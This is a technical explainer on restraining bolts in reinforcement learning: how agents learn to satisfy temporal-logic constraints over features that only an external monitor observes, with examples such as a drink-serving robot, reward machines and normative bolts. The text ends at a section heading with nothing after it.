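# When a learning agent can satisfy constraints on features it cannot observe

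## The problem: an agent judged on things it does not see

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The people who deploy an agent often also want its behaviour over time to satisfy a constraint, such as finishing a job without ever entering a forbidden area. The usual methods assume that the agent can observe whatever the constraint is about. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. It asks whether an agent with one set of sensors can learn to satisfy a constraint that refers only to what an outside authority's different sensors report.

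The term "restraining bolt" comes from *Star Wars*, where owners fit the bolts to droids to limit their behaviour. In the research problem, the bolt is a device with its own sensors that checks the agent's behaviour against the constraint, gives the agent extra reward for satisfying it, and signals to the agent how far the constraint has progressed. The bolt influences the agent only through the reward and the signal, and does not block any action.

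### Decision processes, fluents and automata

The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to every transition. "Markov" means that the current state predicts what comes next as well as the whole history does. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reinforcement learning agent starts out knowing $S$ and $A$ but has to discover the transition probabilities and rewards by acting.

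In an ordinary MDP with discounted rewards, some optimal policy needs only the current state. Constraints over time upset this, because whether an action is acceptable now can depend on what happened earlier. To state such constraints precisely, researchers use fluents, which are true-or-false properties of the world that can change from one moment to the next ("the door is open"). A trace is a finite sequence $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ in which each $\ell_t$ lists the fluents that are true at step $t$. Linear temporal logic on finite traces, abbreviated LTLf, is a language for describing traces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give its formal meaning, and three of its operators are enough here:

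- "always $\varphi$" is true if $\varphi$ holds at every step from now to the end of the trace;
- "eventually $\varphi$" is true if $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step of the trace;
- "$\varphi_1$ until $\varphi_2$" is true if $\varphi_2$ holds now or at some later step, and $\varphi_1$ holds at every step before that one.

Patrizi's course slides, *Linear Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, give everyday examples such as "Always, if a person requests coffee, then eventually that person gets coffee" and a robot that must stay out of a restricted area until it has permission. Because the traces are finite, "always eventually $\varphi$" means only that $\varphi$ holds at the last step, whereas on an infinite run it means that $\varphi$ keeps recurring forever.

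Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one step at a time and accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. The automaton has a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta$ that takes the current automaton state $q$ and the current fluents to the next automaton state. It accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of eventually reaching the goal while always avoiding hazards. Three states are enough for this constraint. The automaton starts in "waiting", and only "satisfied" is accepting.

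| Current automaton state | Hazard true | Goal true, no hazard | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | broken | satisfied | waiting |
| satisfied | broken | satisfied | satisfied |
| broken | broken | broken | broken |

In a three-step trace, suppose nothing happens at first, then the agent reaches the goal, then it steps on a hazard. The automaton stays in "waiting", moves to "satisfied", then moves to "broken" and rejects the trace. It would have accepted the trace without the last step. If the constraint were "no hazard until the goal", the automaton would also have three states, but "satisfied" would be permanent because hazards are allowed once the agent reaches the goal.

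The automaton state records only whether the agent has reached the goal safely so far, not when, where or how. But the automaton for a complicated formula can be enormous, in the worst case doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### One world, two sets of sensors

Let $w$ be the complete state of the world at some moment. The agent's sensors extract from $w$ the agent features $s$, and the bolt's sensors extract from the same $w$ the fluents $\ell$. De Giacomo and colleagues take the two sets of features to be disjoint, for simplicity. In a shorter version of the work, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Restraining Bolts for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe the agent's features as low-level and the bolt's as high-level and symbolic. A run of the world $w_1, \dots, w_n$ thus leaves two parallel records, $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$. The agent's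 original reward depends on the $s$ record, and the constraint depends on the $\ell$ record. One step of the process goes like this:

1. The agent chooses an action $a$ on the basis of $s$ and $q$.
2. The world moves from $w$ to $w'$.
3. The agent's sensors report $s'$, and the bolt's sensors report $\ell'$.
4. The bolt updates the automaton state to $q' = \delta(q, \ell')$ and works out whether a reward $r$ is due.
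5. The bolt sends $q'$ and $r$ to the agent. The fluents $\ell'$ themselves stay inside the bolt.

The agent gets $q$ because it may have to act differently at different stages of the constraint.

None of these steps uses a rule that turns $s$ into $\ell$. Most work that combines reinforcement learning with temporal logic does use one. A labelling function $L(s)$ computes the true propositions from the state that the policy reads, and the automaton advances on the result, as in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025). With a restraining bolt no such function need exist, since two moments with identical $s$ can have different $\ell$. In classical knowledge representation, a designer would have to connect the two vocabularies with axioms, which De Giacomo and colleagues call "glue". In their approach, the connection comes from the environment instead.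 When a robot hands over a glass, one change in $w$ alters both the robot's readings and the bolt's. *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, a follow-up by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, also says that the connection arises from the agent's interaction with its environment, so nobody has to formalise it.

The set-up assumes a fixed joint distribution of the next $s$ and $\ell$ given the current $s$, $\ell$ and action. Neither the agent nor the bolt has access to this distribution. De Giacomo and colleagues consider the assumption undemanding because one can always add properties to $\ell$ until it holds. They derive from it a theorem that an agent reading only $q$ and $s$ can learn an optimal policy, but the theorem needs a stronger assumption than this one.

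This separation is useful in practice because whoever builds the bolt only needs to know roughly how large the agent's original rewards are. They don't need access to the agent's internals, and they can fit the same bolt to quite different agents.

### The drink-serving robot

The running example in this literature is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. Its sensors report its own position and the locations of the drinks, snacks and people. It can move, pick things up and hand them over, and it earns a reward for each delivery. In Varricchione and colleagues' version, the room is a two-dimensional grid, the drinks are coke and beer, the snacks are biscuits and chips, and the robot carries one item at a time. The robot cannot tell one kind of person from another and does not remember whom it has served. Without a bolt, it learns to take any item to any person by the shortest path.

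The robot must serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and must not serve alcohol to minors. Checking this constraint requires knowing each guest's identity, age and items already received, which the bolt perceives but the robot does not.

If a single under-age guest wanted only drinks, and any number of them, the three-state automaton above would be enough, with "goal" replaced by "the guest receives a drink" and "hazard" by "the guest receives alcohol". The full constraint needs more states. Suppose there are two guests, and the fluents report their ages and any delivery happening at the current step. The automaton then has to track which of the four required deliveries have taken place, which takes sixteen states, plus a seventeenth for a broken constraint.

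De Giacomo and colleagues tested this case in simulation, with two guests, two kinds of drink and two kinds of snack. After about a minute of simulation, the robot had converged on a policy that satisfied the constraint. However, the guests sat at tables in fixed, known positions. If each guest always has the same seat, a robot that senses its own position can learn to treat the left-hand table differently from the right-hand one, using position as a substitute for identity and age. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn without a written mapping between $s$ and $\ell$, but much weaker evidence that the robot would succeed at a party where people walk around.

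For a real party, De Giacomo and colleagues suggested that the bolt could get its information about guests from a commercial service, Microsoft's Face API. Microsoft later announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would stop offering age estimates to new customers from June 21, 2022. This does not change the formal problem, but the problem assumes that the bolt's sensors report the fluents correctly, which is hard to ensure for a fluent such as age.

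### What counts as satisfying the constraint

De Giacomo and colleagues aim for an agent that conforms to the constraint "as much as possible", a phrase that covers several standards. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) gives standard definitions of the two strictest. A policy satisfies a constraint surely if every possible run under that policy satisfies it. Probabilities don't matter under this standard, and the environment is treated as an adversary. A policy satisfies the constraint almost surely if the runs that satisfy it have total probability one. If neither standard is attainable, a third option is best-achievable satisfaction, the highest probability of satisfying the constraint that any permitted policy reaches.

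Suppose the robot's gripper slips on one attempt in ten, independently each time, and the robot may retry for as long as it likes. A run in which the gripper slips forever is possible but has probability zero, so the robot can deliver the drink almost surely but not surely. If the evening ends after five attempts, the robot fails with probability $0.1^5$, so the highest achievable probability of delivery is 0.99999. With a fixed limit on the number of steps and finitely many outcomes at each step, sure and almost-sure satisfaction are the same, because every run that can happen has positive probability. De Giacomo and colleagues cut off their training episodes after a maximum number of actions, so the distinction that matters in such episodes is between certainty and a high probability.

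A permitted policy may use only the information the agent receives, and this can lower the best achievable figure a lot. For example, suppose the party rule now says that adults must get beer and minors must get coke, a new guest arrives each evening, and seven in ten guests are adults. A robot that could sense age would satisfy the rule with probability 1, but a robot with no clue to the guest's age can do no better than always serve beer, which satisfies the rule with probability 0.7.

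However, an agent can sometimes satisfy a constraint without observing the fluents it depends on. Under the original rule, a robot that serves only coke never gives alcohol to a minor, whatever the guests' ages. Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) study this kind of guarantee in general in *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*. They construct controllers that read only some of the variables in an LTLf formula and must make the formula true for every possible sequence of values of the others. In one of their small examples, a controller that reads both inputs finishes in one step, while a controller that reads only one input needs two steps but still guarantees the formula.

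The best-achievable probability is also much easier to define than to compute. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) studies decision processes in which the agent's observations do not fully reveal the state. It notes that for temporal-logic objectives on infinite runs, no algorithm finds the optimal policy in every case.

A restraining bolt that works only through reward does not by itself guarantee that the agent meets any of these standards. De Giacomo and colleagues say explicitly that they do not guarantee the agent will satisfy the constraints, either during training or after it. *Pure-Past Action Masking*, a later paper by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, including De Giacomo (2024), keeps the two separate sets of features but removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices. This can guarantee that the agent satisfies a safety constraint.

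### Control, information and learning

An agent with a bolt may fail to satisfy its constraint for any of three different reasons, and their remedies have little in common.

The agent may be unable to affect the fluents in the way the constraint requires. If the bar has run out of everything except beer, no policy gives an under-age guest a permissible drink, and better sensors or longer training would not change that. De Giacomo and colleagues were referring to this problem when they wrote "You can't teach pigs to fly." It can arise because whoever writes the constraint can choose any fluents and any formula, including ones the agent has no power over.

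Alternatively, the agent may be able to take the right action but lack the information to identify it. The robot that must give beer to adults and coke to minors can reach both bottles, but it cannot tell which one each guest should get. An extra sensor, a memory of some earlier clue, or a more informative signal from the bolt would help.

Finally, an agent may fail to learn a good policy even when one exists that uses only what the agent receives. If the bolt gives its reward only after four correct deliveries, an agent that explores at random will rarely receive it. De Giacomo and colleagues dealt with this by giving part of the reward early, as the automaton advanced. The sizes of the rewards can also favor breaking the constraint. Suppose each delivery earns 1 and the bolt gives 2 at the end of the evening if the constraint holds. A robot that stops after its four correct deliveries collects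 6, while a robot that ignores the constraint and makes ten deliveries collects 10. An agent that learns perfectly will then learn to break the constraint unless someone raises the bolt's reward. De Giacomo and colleagues left the choice of reward scale outside their paper.

The experiments mainly test learning, and only in cases where it was going to succeed. They use tasks that the agents could perform, with time limits long enough that training would always find a policy that satisfies the constraint.

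## How the constrained fluents can depend on what the agent sees and does

The restraining-bolt problem does not specify how the fluents relate to the agent's features and actions. The relation can be so tight that the agent could work out every fluent for itself, or so loose that nothing it does affects them. What a policy can achieve depends greatly on how tight the relation is, and in most later frameworks it is very tight.

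### Six kinds of dependence, from strongest to weakest

In the formulas below, $s$ and $a$ are the agent's current features and action, $s'$ and $\ell'$ are the features and fluents at the next step, and $h$ is the agent's complete record of features and actions so far, including $s$ and $a$.

The tightest relation is a labelling function that yields the fluents from a single step:

$$\ell' = L(s, a, s')$$

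Suppose a party has two guests who never leave their seats, an adult on the left and a minor on the right. "The minor receives alcohol" is then true exactly when the robot stands at the right-hand table and lets go of a beer. A robot that knows $L$, or has learned it, can run the constraint automaton itself, so the bolt's signal saves it that computation but adds no information.

Sometimes one step is not enough, but the agent's whole record is:

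$$\ell' = H(h, s')$$

A fluent such as "the guest on the left has already had a drink" may depend on something the robot did an hour ago. If nobody else is serving, the robot can determine whether the guest has had a drink from a record of its own deliveries, but not from its present position and cargo. A policy with enough memory can then do whatever a policy with access to the fluents could do, but a policy based only on $s$ can't.

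An agent may need memory because it cannot currently see everything relevant. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) distinguishes this from memory that the task itself requires. Even an agent that sees everything relevant may have to remember how much of the task it has completed. The drink-serving robot can need memory for both reasons at once.

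The experiments whose results De Giacomo and colleagues plotted in 2019 all seem to belong to these two kinds. In one, the party guests sat in fixed positions. In another, a small robot on a 5-by-7 grid had to visit coloured cells in a set order. The robot sensed its position and heading, while the bolt sensed the colour of the current cell and whether the robot had just beeped to mark a visit. The colours never moved, so the robot's position and action determined both fluents. The third experiment used the video game Breakout, where the agent had to clear columns of bricks from left to right. The bolt tracked which bricks remained, and the agent saw only its paddle and the ball. But a record of the ball's past positions would in principle show which bricks were gone.

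A bolt can also help with fluents that the agent's record leaves open, if the automaton state has stored what is missing:

$$\ell' = f(q, s, a, s')$$

If this equation held from the first step, it would add nothing to the previous kind, because an agent that knew $f$ and the automaton could calculate every $q$ from its own record. It does add something when the fluents depend on a hidden fact early on and the automaton keeps track of that fact. One example is the rule that adults get beer and minors get coke, with one guest per evening. The rule can be written so that it mentions age only at the start: either the guest is now a minor, and eventually gets coke and never beer, or the guest is now an adult, and eventually gets beer and never coke. The automaton for this formula must enter different states for minors and adults as soon as the bolt has detected the guest's age. From then on, until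 someone breaks the rule, $q$ and the robot's own step determine all the fluents, so a robot that reads $q$ can serve the right drink every time.

Another formula for the same rule checks the guest's age at delivery. It requires that a delivery eventually happens, that any guest who receives beer is an adult, and that any guest who receives coke is a minor. Since a guest's age doesn't change during the evening, exactly the same evenings satisfy both formulas. But the second automaton needs only the states "waiting", "satisfied" and "broken". It stays in "waiting" until the delivery whether the guest is an adult or a minor, so the robot can't infer the guest's age from $q$. If seven in ten guests are adults, the robot's best policy is again to always serve beer, which succeeds with probability 0.7. Whether the automaton state supplies the missing information can therefore depend on how the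 constraint is phrased.

In a weaker relation, the agent's record changes the odds of a fluent without settling it:

$$P(\ell' \mid h, s') \text{ varies with } h \text{ and } s', \text{ but is not always 0 or 1}$$

A correlation helps only if it is strong enough to change what the agent does. Suppose the robot has a clock, half the guests come early, and 45% of early guests and 95% of late guests are adults, so 70% of all guests are still adults. The robot should serve coke early and beer late, which succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 0.55 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.75$. If the shares were 50% and 90%, the time would still be correlated with whether a guest is an adult, but the clock would not help, because coke would never be the better choice.

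An agent may also change a fluent without ever seeing the result:

$$P(\ell' \mid \ell, a) \text{ varies with } a, \quad\text{but}\quad P(s' \mid s, a, \ell) = P(s' \mid s, a)$$

Imagine that the robot serves a minor from a punch machine with one button, which switches between alcoholic and alcohol-free punch. None of the robot's sensors show the setting, the machine is equally likely to start in either one, and $q$ does not change until the guest drinks. However often the robot presses the button, it serves alcohol half the time. Now replace the button with one that always selects alcohol-free punch. The robot presses it once and succeeds every time, still without knowing what was in the machine before. With a fluent like this, an agent can only be sure of success if some sequence of actions works whatever the starting value. (If the robot knew the starting value, it could count its own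 presses, and the fluent would be a function of its record again.)

At the far end, the fluents go their own way:

$$P(\ell' \mid \ell_0, \dots, \ell_t, h, s') = P(\ell' \mid \ell_0, \dots, \ell_t)$$

"It must not rain during the party" is such a constraint. As long as the robot can't end the party early, every policy satisfies it with the same probability. The bolt's reward then adds the same amount on average whatever the robot does, so the bolt doesn't change which policies are optimal.

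### Seeing a fluent and influencing it

Even a perfect labelling function only lets an agent determine the fluents from its features, not control them. For example, a robot with a clock can tell whether it is after ten o'clock but cannot change that. Conversely, a robot with a button that always selects alcohol-free punch can control whether its choice is alcohol-free even if it cannot detect alcohol.

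| | The robot's actions affect it | The robot's actions don't affect it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's features show it | whether the robot is handing over a beer | whether it is after ten o'clock |
| The robot's features don't show it | whether the punch contains alcohol | whether the guest is a minor |

Most constraints combine fluents from different cells of this table. "No alcohol to minors" and "beer for adults and coke for minors" both involve the guest's age, which the robot doesn't see or influence, and the drink it serves, which it both sees and influences. Yet the robot can be sure of satisfying only the first, by serving coke to everyone. So whether a constraint is satisfiable depends on how the formula combines its fluents, and can't be determined by checking each fluent separately.

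### The labelling function in reward machines

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that changes state as high-level events occur and outputs rewards along the way, much like a constraint automaton with rewards attached. *FORM* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which a labelling function $L: S \times A \times S \to O$ maps each step of the agent's decision process to a set of events. This definition makes the events depend only on the state, action and next state, which is the tightest of the six relations.

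One example is OfficeWorld, a common test environment described in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026). The agent moves around a grid of 12 by 9 cells and observes its position. Its task may be to visit a coffee machine and then an office. A step left from cell (4, 6) to cell (3, 6) always produces the event "coffee", because there is a coffee machine in cell (3, 6).

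With the labelling function, the agent can work out the events and update the machine state itself, so it doesn't need an outside device. The labelling function also helps with verification. De Giacomo and colleagues note that formally checking that an optimal policy satisfies the constraint requires first modelling how actions affect the fluents. A known labelling function and a model of how $s$ changes together provide that model.

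Parac and colleagues call the assumption of a perfect labelling function a key limitation, because real detectors make mistakes. They replace it with a probability that each event occurred, given $s$, $a$ and $s'$. In their worked example, a coffee detector is right 99% of the time both at coffee machines and elsewhere, and 2 of the 108 cells contain a machine. When the detector fires, the probability that the agent has really reached one is

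$$\frac{0.99 \times 2}{0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 106} \approx 0.65$$

This looks like the statistical relation above, but it is milder in OfficeWorld. The coffee machines don't move and the agent sees its own position, so after enough visits it could in principle learn that cell (3, 6) always has coffee. The fluent is still a function of $s$, and the uncertainty comes from the detector. In the bar example, by contrast, the robot could not learn a new guest's age however many trips it had made. Parac and colleagues also assume that the agent finds out with certainty when an episode ends and whether it reached the goal, for example from a human supervisor, who would then be doing part of the bolt's job.

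Other researchers keep the labelling function but don't require users to write it. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, put formulas over the raw observation on the machine's transitions, so that a transition might fire when the agent's coordinates are (3, 6). *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) assumes the machine is known and trains a neural network to map states to symbols. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses the same technique for agents whose tasks are given as temporal-logic formulas.

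Dewidar and Umili (2025, *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*) learn the machine and the labelling function together. Their network assigns a probability to each symbol, and the model uses these probabilities to update a distribution over machine states, from which it predicts the reward. Training adjusts all the parameters to make the predicted rewards match those the agent received. They tested this on navigation tasks in which the agent saw either its coordinates or a 64-by-64-pixel image. The method generally beat agents with recurrent neural networks, the usual way to give a learning agent memory. The gap was widest on tasks with items that the agent must always avoid, which Dewidar and Umili attribute to the immediate negative reward for a violation. However, they supplied the correct number of symbols in advance.

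All of these methods learn a function of what the agent sees. If two situations are identical in $s$ but differ in $\ell$, the network cannot distinguish them whatever its weights, and the best it can do is output how often each symbol occurs on average. This difference from the 2019 problem is easy to overlook. Dewidar and Umili cite the restraining-bolt paper among methods that assume the propositions are perfectly observable, but only the bolt observes them, not the agent.

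### Normative restraining bolts

Some work on restraining bolts also uses the labelling function. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts the bolt to social, ethical and legal norms. Its bolt punishes violations instead of rewarding compliance, because agents that earned a reward for every step without a violation prolonged their episodes to collect more.

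The definition of a bolt also changed, though less conspicuously. In 2019 a bolt was a pair $\langle \mathcal{L}, \{(\varphi_i, r_i)\} \rangle$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of possible combinations of fluents and $r_i$ is the reward for formula $\varphi_i$. The 2024 definition has the same form, but its first element, $L$, is a function from the agent's states to sets of propositions. The automaton reads $L(s) \cup \{a\}$, the labels of the current state plus the action, because some norms forbid an action regardless of its outcome. This definition doesn't cover fluents whose values the agent's state doesn't determine.

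In 2025 Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, defined the labels on state-action pairs, $L: S \times Act \to 2^{AP}$, where $AP$ is the set of propositions. They let a bolt and a decision process go together only "provided their labelling functions are identical". With a single norm, the agent then learns on pairs $(q, s)$, with transition probabilities

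$$Pr'(q, s, a, q', s') = \begin{cases} Pr(s, a, s') & \text{if } L(s, a) \text{ takes the automaton from } q \text{ to } q' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$, $s$ and $a$ determine $q'$, and $s'$ depends only on $s$ and $a$. The pair $(q, s)$ is therefore Markov by construction, whereas the 2019 theorem requires an extra independence condition to get the same result.

This provides guarantees that the original bolt lacks. Neufeld and colleagues prove that if every state has an action that is best for all the norms at once, one policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm. If the norms conflict and the designer ranks them, some policy is optimal for the first norm, optimal for the second among the policies that are optimal for the first, and so on. They also compute punishments that make this policy optimal for the agent.

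A simulated merchant who collects wood and ore and sells them at a market illustrates this. Its first norm is to reach the market before sunset, and its second is to stay out of dangerous areas. With only the second norm, the merchant circles near home until time runs out. With both norms, and computed punishments of 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, it crosses one dangerous area that it can't avoid and goes around another, although going through that one would bring in more resources. So the theorems guarantee only as few violations as the ranking allows, which may be more than zero.

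The drawback is that the bolt no longer has sensors of its own. Two moments with the same $s$ and $a$ must have the same labels, so a designer cannot combine a bolt that reads guests' ages with a robot whose state doesn't include them. The designer could add age to the robot's state, but then the robot would have the sensor it was supposed to do without, and the designer would have to know how each agent represents the world before fitting a bolt to it. The merchant does not have this problem, because its state includes the type of cell, any attack by bandits, whether the sun is down and what it is carrying, and its norms refer to nothing else.

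Another difference from the 2019 problem is that the punishments are computed with a form of value iteration, which requires the transition probabilities. In the 2019 problem, neither the agent nor the bolt has these. The computation took about two and a half hours for the two norms above. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026), a later thesis from the same group, adds a bolt that excuses violations when the human values behind a norm justify them.

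### Inferring the labels from behaviour

When nobody has written down the labelling function, an observer can sometimes recover it by watching an agent that already knows its task. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, began with the easier case in which the observer knows the labels but not the machine. The observer sees how an expert acts in each state after each history of labels, but not the rewards or the machine state. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. Each such pair constrains the unknown machine, and a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints, looks for a machine that meets all the constraints.

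Shehab and colleagues (2026) treat the labelling function as unknown as well, and the solver looks for both at once. They prove that histories of length $|S| \cdot u_{\max}^2$ are always long enough, where $|S|$ is the number of states in the environment and $u_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the number of machine states. If the true machine and a candidate run side by side, there are at most $|S| \cdot u_{\max}^2$ combinations of environment state, true machine state and candidate machine state. Any longer history therefore passes through some combination twice, and cutting out the stretch in between doesn't change where the history ends.

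For a 4-by-4 grid and a four-state machine, the bound is 256 steps, but nine were enough in practice. In a simulated warehouse, the method correctly separated the pickup cell, the drop-off cell, the four danger cells and the remaining cells without using any labels. In a task of patrolling four rooms in order, it found 36 solutions that differed only in the names of the labels and machine states. The full method had to process 414 million pairs of histories, which took about 25 gigabytes. A version that picks informative pairs used about 290,000 pairs and half the computing time, but it had to use histories of up to 13 steps.

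The observer can't recover the names themselves. It can learn that four cells belong together and that the expert avoids them, but not that they are dangerous. Different machines can also produce the same behaviour, which is a particular problem for constraints. In one of the 2025 examples by Shehab and colleagues, a robot must stack blocks in one arrangement and then another, without passing through a forbidden one. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives no reward from then on. Its later actions make no difference in either case, so the expert acts at random, and an observer can't tell the state where it has kept the rule from the one where it has broken it. The true machine has four states, but a three-state machine also fitted the data, and more than 1,000 machines fitted when the solver could use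 up to four states.

Both papers also assume that the labels are a function of the environment state that the observer sees, so neither method would recover a bolt with private sensors. Suppose the expert is a robot that learns each guest's age from $q$ and always serves adults beer and minors coke. An observer who sees only the robot's features sees it serve beer seven times in ten and coke three times in ten, in the same place and after the same history. A machine with a single state and a random choice of drink matches these frequencies exactly. A second robot that copied the random choice would serve the right drink with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, compared with $0.7$ if it always served beer.

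## Why the policy needs the automaton state

A policy that reads only the agent's features can fail even when those features reveal every fluent. A constraint is about a sequence of events, and the features may be the same at two different stages of the sequence.

### A corridor with three cells

Three cells, A, C and B, lie in a row from left to right. The agent starts in C, senses which cell it is in, and must move to a neighbouring cell at every step. It has three moves, and the constraint is to visit A and then B. The only way to do this is to go left, right and right again.

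The agent has to choose a direction in C twice, and the correct choice is different each time. A deterministic policy based on position alone makes the same choice both times, so it always fails. A randomised policy that goes left from C with probability $p$ has to pick left the first time and right the second, so it succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. A policy that also depends on the automaton state $q$ can go left until the agent has visited A and right afterwards, so it succeeds with probability 1.

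Without the time limit, an agent that flips a fair coin in C would satisfy the constraint almost surely, though it would take seven moves on average instead of three.

Better sensors for "at A" and "at B" wouldn't help, since the position already determines both, but some other features would. An agent that sensed the direction of its last move could keep going the same way until it reached an end. An agent that counted its moves could go left on the first and right on the third, but counting becomes unreliable if moves can fail. Suppose each move has a one in ten chance of failing, which leaves the agent where it was, and the agent has more time. After two attempts, it could be in C because it has been to A and back (probability 0.81) or because both attempts failed (0.01). The automaton state distinguishes the two cases.

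*Symbol Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning agents for non-Markovian rewards* (Cipollone, 2020) has a similar example with images. An agent controls a light switch and earns a reward if, by the end, the light has gone on and off exactly once. It sees the same picture of a dark room before it has used the switch and after the light has gone off again. It should flip the switch in the first case and leave it alone in the second.

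### What the bolt sends

The successful run in the corridor looks like this, if the bolt pays a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts:

| Moves made | Cell ($s$) | True fluents ($\ell$) | Automaton state ($q$) | Bolt's reward | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | none | waiting for A | 0 | left |
| 1 | A | at A | waiting for B | 0 | right |
| 2 | C | none | waiting for B | 0 | right |
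| 3 | B | at B | satisfied | 1 | none left |

The bolt updates $q$ after each move, before the agent chooses the next one. The agent is in C in both the first and third rows, but $q$ differs between them, so the policy can prescribe a different move in each.

The automaton states have names only to help the reader. The agent receives an arbitrary label such as "state 2", without the formula, the transition function $\delta$ or which states are accepting, so, as De Giacomo and colleagues point out, it can't predict how an action will change $q$ before trying it. If there are several constraints, the bolt runs an automaton for each and sends the agent all their states.

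De Giacomo and colleagues also say that this signal does not reveal the fluents. This is true of their exact values, but an agent that has worked out $\delta$ can narrow them down, because $\ell'$ must be one of the combinations that take the automaton from $q$ to $q'$. In the corridor, a change from "waiting for A" to "waiting for B" means that "at A" has just become true. Sometimes this information arrives too late to be useful. Under the rule against serving alcohol to minors, a robot that hands over a beer and sees the automaton move to "broken" can infer that the guest is a minor, but it has already broken the rule. If it hands over a coke, it learns nothing about the guest's age.

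How the agent receives $q$ also affects learning. Cipollone's agents played video games, and each input was four frames of 84 by 84 pixels (28,224 numbers). Cipollone expected $q$ to have very little influence on a network's output if it were just one more input. Training a separate network for each automaton state would leave too little data for the rarely visited states. Cipollone therefore used a single network whose final layer computes a separate column of action values for each automaton state, and $q$ selects the column.

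*Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the label with an encoding of the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied. For instance, after the agent visits A, "eventually A, and then eventually B" becomes "eventually B". This gives the agent more information than a state number, because two tasks with similar remainders can have similar encodings.

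### An automaton made for judging

De Giacomo and colleagues use the minimal automaton for each formula, the one with the fewest states. It is unique, and a standard result called the Myhill–Nerode theorem describes its states. Two histories of fluents $x$ and $y$ are equivalent if no continuation separates them:

$$x \sim y \iff \text{for every continuation } z,\ xz \text{ is accepted exactly when } yz \text{ is}$$

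The minimal automaton has one state for each class of equivalent histories. The corridor has three classes: histories without a visit to A, histories with a visit to A but none to B since, and histories that already satisfy the constraint. A visit to B next separates the first class from the second, because it completes the constraint only in the second.

So $q$ contains exactly what a judge needs to decide, now or later, whether the agent has satisfied the constraint. The agent may need more than $q$ to act, because it also has to predict the effects of its actions, and two histories that are equivalent for the judge can differ in what the agent can do next.

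The approach comes from work in which this difference did not matter. In *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) studied decision processes whose rewards depend on the whole history but whose transitions depend only on the current state and action. They added the automaton states to the process's state and proved that the result is minimal if each automaton is. Their formulas were about the same features that the agent observed, so the agent's own state was enough to predict what would happen next, and $q$ was needed only for the rewards. With a restraining bolt, the agent's state no longer includes the fluents, so $q$ may be needed for prediction too, although nothing in its construction ensures that it can help.

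*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. The environment has a corridor and three rooms, and the agent senses which of these it is in. The first room contains a key, the second is locked and contains a toilet, and the third contains a sofa. The agent earns a reward if it sits on the sofa after visiting the toilet, but sitting down before then ends the episode without a reward. A reward machine with two states, "toilet not yet visited" and "toilet visited", gives the correct reward in every case.

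An agent in the corridor that hasn't yet visited the toilet should enter the locked room if it has the key and fetch the key if it doesn't. But the reward machine is in the same state in both cases, so the agent has the same problem as the position-only agent with its three cells. Wu and colleagues add a second automaton, a transition machine, whose state makes it possible to predict the next area from the current area and action. The area and the two machine states together are Markov. In their set-up, events such as picking up the key can be computed from the agent's observations, so the agent can run both machines. A bolt without a key sensor couldn't supply the missing state.

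The Myhill–Nerode theorem also explains why the two phrasings of the beer-and-coke rule gave the robot different information. The two formulas agree on every evening that can happen, but disagree on traces in which a guest's age changes halfway through. A minimal automaton has to classify those impossible traces correctly too, which requires storing the guest's initial age for one formula but not for the other. A designer who simplified the automaton that stores the age by ignoring impossible traces could end up with the one that doesn't, and the robot would then have to guess the guest's age.

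Designers can use a larger automaton than the minimal one. In the less informative automaton, they could split "waiting" into "waiting, guest is a minor" and "waiting, guest is an adult". The automaton would still accept exactly the same traces, but the robot could serve the right drink every time. But the designer would have to know what the robot can't sense, which makes it less convenient to fit one bolt to many different agents. The agent would also have more states to learn about. Whether the extra states are necessary depends on the independence condition, which the next section covers.

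### The bolt has to stay attached

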